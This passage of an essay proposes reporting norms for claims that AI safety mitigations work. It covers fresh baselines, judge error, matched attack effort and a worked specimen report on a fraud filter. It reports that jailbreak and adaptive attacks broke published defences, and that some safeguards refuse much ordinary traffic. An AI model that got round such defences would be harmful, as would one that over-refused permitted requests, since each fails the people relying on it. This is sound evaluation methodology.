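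Other results are correct but cover less than readers assume. Anthropic's 86% figure applies only to synthetic attacks, and GPT-5's 27% compliance rate applies only to conversations that were likely to go wrong. An extra sentence would have made these limits clear wherever the figures were repeated.

Prompts chosen from a model's failures can cause both problems. A fresh run corrects the measurement error, but the result still misleads if a report presents that model's particular weak spots as a general difference between two models.

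### Proposed reporting norms

The first six norms in this table apply to any claim that a mitigation reduced failures. Whether the other five apply depends on what the report claims.

| What to state | Case that shows why | When it is needed |
|---|---|---|
| A fresh run of the unmitigated model, with the same judge and settings | UDDIA's toxicity score fell 29% on rescoring, with no change to the text | Always |
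| The rule for choosing prompts, and the model it was applied to | OpenAI did not name the models behind its 2025 mental health test | Always |
| Absolute and relative reductions, with uncertainty intervals | The toxicity filter's effect was 56 points or 94%, depending on the prompts and measure | Always |
| The number of tries per prompt | Plain requests to Llama 2 succeeded 0% of the time with one try and 50% with 100, under one judge | Always |
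| The judge's errors, for each model | A judge put o1 nearly nine points ahead of Claude, and people put it two points ahead | Always |
| A sentence limiting the claim | Readers could take the 27% as a rate for all distressed users | Always |
| Results on both hard and representative prompts | Hateful replies fell 87% on hard prompts and 53% in real use | Claims about ordinary use |
| Equal attack effort against both models | Anthropic's bounty programmes had no comparison group attacking an unguarded Claude | Claims that a defence made attacks harder |
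| The cost to harmless use | The prototype that withstood 4,720 hours of attacks refused 44% of ordinary traffic | Claims that a mitigation is worth deploying |
| A no-effect control | Training a model on its own answers slightly changed how harmful it was | Claims about what caused the effect |
| A simple competing mitigation | Prompts and filters matched some unlearning methods | Claims that a complex method is worthwhile or removes knowledge |

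A worst-case security claim doesn't need a base rate for how often ordinary users attempt an attack. If a developer says that skilled attackers failed to break a system in 1,700 hours, readers need to know who the attackers were, what access they had and what counted as success. The developer needs a baseline only to credit a particular mitigation with the result. Similarly, a claim about typical conversations doesn't need to be tested with an adaptive attack.

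Attack effort can be equal even when the prompts differ. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of ten government members, says that testers should always score answers the same way. It allows prompts to differ if the aim is to find out what each model is capable of, because a prompt that suits one model may not suit another. For a jailbreak defence, this would mean giving attackers the same time, tools and number of tries against each version and letting them write whatever prompts work.

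A report should also state the date and exact model version of the fresh run. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety testing, requires both for a reproducible claim, along with a record of whether the result held after the provider updated its system.

To estimate the judge's errors, people need to check some of its verdicts on each model. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) checked 100 randomly chosen verdicts and recommends checking extra responses near the border between a safe answer and a failure to refuse, because small changes in where the judge draws that line affect the failure rate most. A hundred checks per model can detect only large differences. If the judge is wrong about 5 of 100 responses, its true error rate could be from about 2% to 11%.

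The baseline also affects measurements of how much a defence harms ordinary use. In *JailbreakBench* (2024), an open test set for attacks and defences, Vicuna refused 9% of 100 harmless requests before any defence was added, while Llama 2 refused more than 60%. The paper reports that the defences didn't add many refusals. The Llama 2 result is weaker evidence that defences spare ordinary use, because the model already refused so many requests that no defence could have raised its refusal rate by 40 percentage points.

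### What existing guidance covers

*CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) is a model from medicine for such a list. It has 30 items that every report of a randomised trial should include, plus a diagram of how many participants entered and left at each stage. The first version was published in 1996. For the 2025 version, 317 people rated possible changes in the first round of a survey, and 30 experts then met to discuss the results. The last two items are an interpretation that balances benefits and harms, and a statement of limitations that covers bias, imprecision and how far the results generalise.

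The diagram would suit safety tests, where it could show how many prompts a team wrote, how many it dropped and why, and how many responses the judge failed to score. For the Harry Potter unlearning test, it would have shown how many questions the researchers discarded to arrive at 35.

Some evidence suggests that such lists help. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of 16,604 trials, in which journals that endorsed CONSORT had more complete reporting on 25 of 27 items. They caution that this doesn't prove the endorsement was the cause. Better journals may have been more likely to endorse CONSORT.

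In AI, the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) comes closest to the proposed norms. Companies that sign it agree to compare the risk when their mitigations are in place with the risk when the model is "fully elicited", meaning after serious technical work to bring out everything it can do. They must also describe how they elicited and scored the model, and provide at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

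The wording of that comparison doesn't require the mitigated model to face the same elicitation as the unmitigated one, so a company could compare a strong attack on the unmitigated model with a weak attack on the mitigated one. A separate appendix does require companies to test their mitigations under attack, which reduces the problem but doesn't guarantee a matched baseline.

The code also has limited reach. Signing is voluntary, and the chairs who led the drafting said in a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the underlying legal obligations. Companies send their full reports to the EU's AI Office and, where necessary, publish a summary without details that are commercially sensitive or could weaken the mitigations.

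McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a more detailed standard for public reports on chemical and biological dangers. They consulted 23 experts and wrote a three-page template. A developer should state which mitigations were active during a test, how many times it ran the test, how uncertain the results are, and whether it compared an automated judge with human graders. One of their examples shows why a report should also state the answer format. OpenAI had turned a published multiple-choice test into open questions to make it harder and more realistic, so its scores weren't comparable with those on the original.

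However, STREAM is about measuring dangerous abilities, and its section on baselines mostly concerns human performance. A developer could follow it closely without testing a model both with and without mitigations. Bowen and colleagues ask for both sets of results, plus a third from tests in which evaluators try to get around the mitigations.

The international network's guidance, published in July 2026, shares several items with STREAM. It also recommends splitting test questions into three sets, with a handful for exploring, typically 70–80% for adjusting prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% for the final result. The network considers failing to keep the final questions separate one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. The same split would prevent a team from tuning a filter's threshold on the same attacks it uses for its reported results. But the guidance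 doesn't cover tests of safeguards, tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, or the interpretation of results, which make up most of what a report on a mitigation needs.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) requested comments on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft of voluntary practices for automated tests. The draft recommends reporting uncertainty and not extending a result beyond its intended scope, according to Smith (2026) in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*. The international network was still citing the draft in July. In *New Report*, NIST also warns that common ways of reporting results can confuse different notions of performance, a problem that also arises with single-try and best-of-many scores. NIST is now taking comments until February 22, 2027, on a draft about measuring uplift, the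 extra help people get from AI.

The UK AI Security Institute's approach suits security claims best. Under its *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, a developer first states what its safeguards must prevent and which attackers it has in mind. It then describes the safeguards, gathers evidence, plans regular retests and decides whether the evidence is sufficient. The safeguards succeed if they meet the stated requirement, so the developer doesn't need a percentage reduction.

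Two other proposals support individual norms. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes a statement of which uses of a result to avoid. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends reporting 95% intervals, publishing the judge's instructions and charting how well judges agree with people.

### How often papers report these things

No audit appears to have counted how often papers on mitigations rerun the baseline, disclose how they selected prompts or report the judge's errors for each model. In a related count, *SoK*, a 2026 review of jailbreak research, found that 20 of the 28 benchmarks, frameworks and surveys it examined relied on attack success rate alone, which leaves out any negative effect on harmless use.

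*Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) examined the code and data behind safety benchmarks. Data was available for 87% of the papers, but only 39% had code that ran without changes (33% for jailbreak benchmarks). Anyone rerunning a baseline may therefore have to repair the code first, which could introduce differences from the original test.

The evidence on attack effort is more worrying but less systematic. According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), researchers no longer test most defences against strong adaptive attacks. The paper's attacks broke 12 well-known defences, mostly with success rates above 90%, although the original papers had reported rates near zero. Those 12 show that the problem affects prominent work, but they aren't a random sample of defence papers.

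Some papers disclose what they leave out. *Beyond the Prompt*, a November 2026 paper on detecting jailbreaks, states in a checklist that it gives attack success rates without confidence intervals or significance tests. This disclosure is useful, but readers still can't tell how much of a difference might be noise.

### A specimen report

Suppose a company announces that a new filter cuts its chatbot's harmful replies about fraud by 88%. Its staff wrote 2,000 requests for help with fraud and kept the 400 that got harmful replies. With the filter on, 48 of those 400 still got harmful replies, which is where the 88% comes from. A complete report on this filter might contain the following.

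| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hard prompts | 2,000 written, 1,600 dropped because the unfiltered chatbot handled them safely on one try, 400 kept. None used to build or tune the filter. |
| Unmitigated model | The same version of the chatbot without the filter, rerun on all 400 prompts with the same system prompt, sampling settings and judge |
| Representative prompts | 20,000 conversations drawn at random from last month's traffic, replayed with and without the filter |
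| Tries | One per prompt, except in a separate test with ten tries where any failure counts |
| Attack effort | 50 requests, with two hours of work on each against each version, by people who could revise their prompts |
| Judge | A classifier, kept at one version. For hard prompts with one try, people checked 40 flagged and 100 unflagged replies from each version. They found 2 false alarms and 3 missed failures without the filter, and 4 of each with it. In the other tests, people confirmed every failure counted. |
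| No-effect control | The same software with the filter set to pass every reply: 236 failures on the 400 hard prompts (59%) |
| Simple alternative | One extra sentence in the system prompt: 100 failures on the 400 hard prompts (25%) |
| Cost to harmless use | Refusals of harmless requests in the replayed traffic rose from 200 to 300 |
| Limit of the claim | The results cover single replies to English requests. The hard-prompt results apply only to requests this chatbot had already failed, and do not forecast the effect in ordinary use. |

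The results table gives 95% intervals in brackets.

| Test | Without filter | With filter | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard prompts, one try | 240 of 400 (60%) | 48 of 400 (12%) | 48 points (42 to 54) | 80% (74% to 85%) |
| Hard prompts, ten tries | 380 of 400 (95%) | 264 of 400 (66%) | 29 points (24 to 34) | 31% (25% to 35%) |
| Adaptive attack | 48 of 50 (96%) | 36 of 50 (72%) | 24 points (10 to 38) | 25% (10% to 37%) |
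| Replayed traffic | 40 of 20,000 (0.20%) | 20 of 20,000 (0.10%) | 0.10 points (0.02 to 0.18) | 50% (15% to 71%) |

For the relative reduction, let a be the number of failures in n replies without the filter and b the number in m replies with it. The ratio of the two failure rates is R = (b/m)/(a/n), and the relative reduction is 1 − R. Treating the two runs as independent, the interval for R goes from R divided by F to R multiplied by F, where

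F = exp(1.96 × √(1/a − 1/n + 1/b − 1/m)).

For the hard prompts with one try, R is 0.20 and F is about 1.32. The interval for R is then 0.15 to 0.26, which gives the 74% to 85% in the table.

The fresh baseline corrects a measurement error. Without the filter, the chatbot fails on 240 of the 400 prompts, so the reduction is 80% instead of 88%. Correcting for the judge's errors lowers it a little more, to about 75%. About 5% of the 240 flagged replies are false alarms, and the judge probably missed failures in 3% of the other 160, so there are about 233 real failures without the filter. The same calculation gives 57 with the filter. The corrected reduction is still rough, because finding 4 missed failures in 100 replies is compatible with a true share of 1% to 10%.

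The other three tests measure different things from the 75%, so they don't correct it. The filter prevents half of the failures in ordinary use, but someone who can try ten times or revise a request will usually get through. It also adds five refusals of harmless requests for every harmful reply it prevents. The extra sentence in the system prompt achieves nearly three quarters of the filter's absolute reduction on the hard prompts, so the company would have to decide whether the remaining reduction is worth the added refusals and expense.

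A better headline would be "In replayed traffic, the filter cut harmful replies about fraud from 20 to 10 per 10,000 and added 50 refusals of harmless requests. Attackers given two hours still succeeded on 72% of requests." This headline is less impressive than "88%", but a customer could use it to decide whether to buy the filter.

### Cost, private data and dangerous prompts

The first objection is that this takes too much work. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that current tests have limitations for practical reasons, and the international network says that which practices testers with few resources should prioritize is an open question.

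The division between essential and conditional norms is one answer. In the specimen, the essential norms require 400 extra chatbot replies and 280 manual checks, which take under five hours at a minute each. The adaptive attacks take 200 hours and the replay needs 40,000 replies, but the company can skip both if it makes no claim about attackers or ordinary use. A small team can therefore publish a sound result on hard prompts, as long as it claims nothing beyond them.

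Companies shouldn't publish users' private conversations, but they can report how they drew the sample, how many replies they tested and how many failed. Outside researchers, who usually can't see these conversations, can use public chats such as WildChat for a rough check.

Regulators can see more than the public, but a few samples won't reveal every error. If a judge has mislabelled 20% of the responses in an evaluation, five random samples, the minimum in the EU code, have a 67% chance of including at least one mislabelled response. If the judge has mislabelled only 5%, the chance falls to 23%. The code lets the AI Office request more samples, which it would need to compare the judge's errors on two models.

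Publishing prompts can also help attackers. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* describes a widely cited jailbreak repository that contains hundreds of successful and highly harmful responses. Keeping test questions private also prevents developers from accidentally training a model on them.

Most of the proposed norms don't require publishing prompts. A report can describe the selection rule, the number of tries and the failure rates without including a working attack. If those details are also sensitive, McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving them to an independent third party, such as an AI security institute, and including its statement in the public report. For a mitigation, the third party should confirm how the developer chose the prompts and rerun at least some of them on both models, since readers of the public version can't do either.
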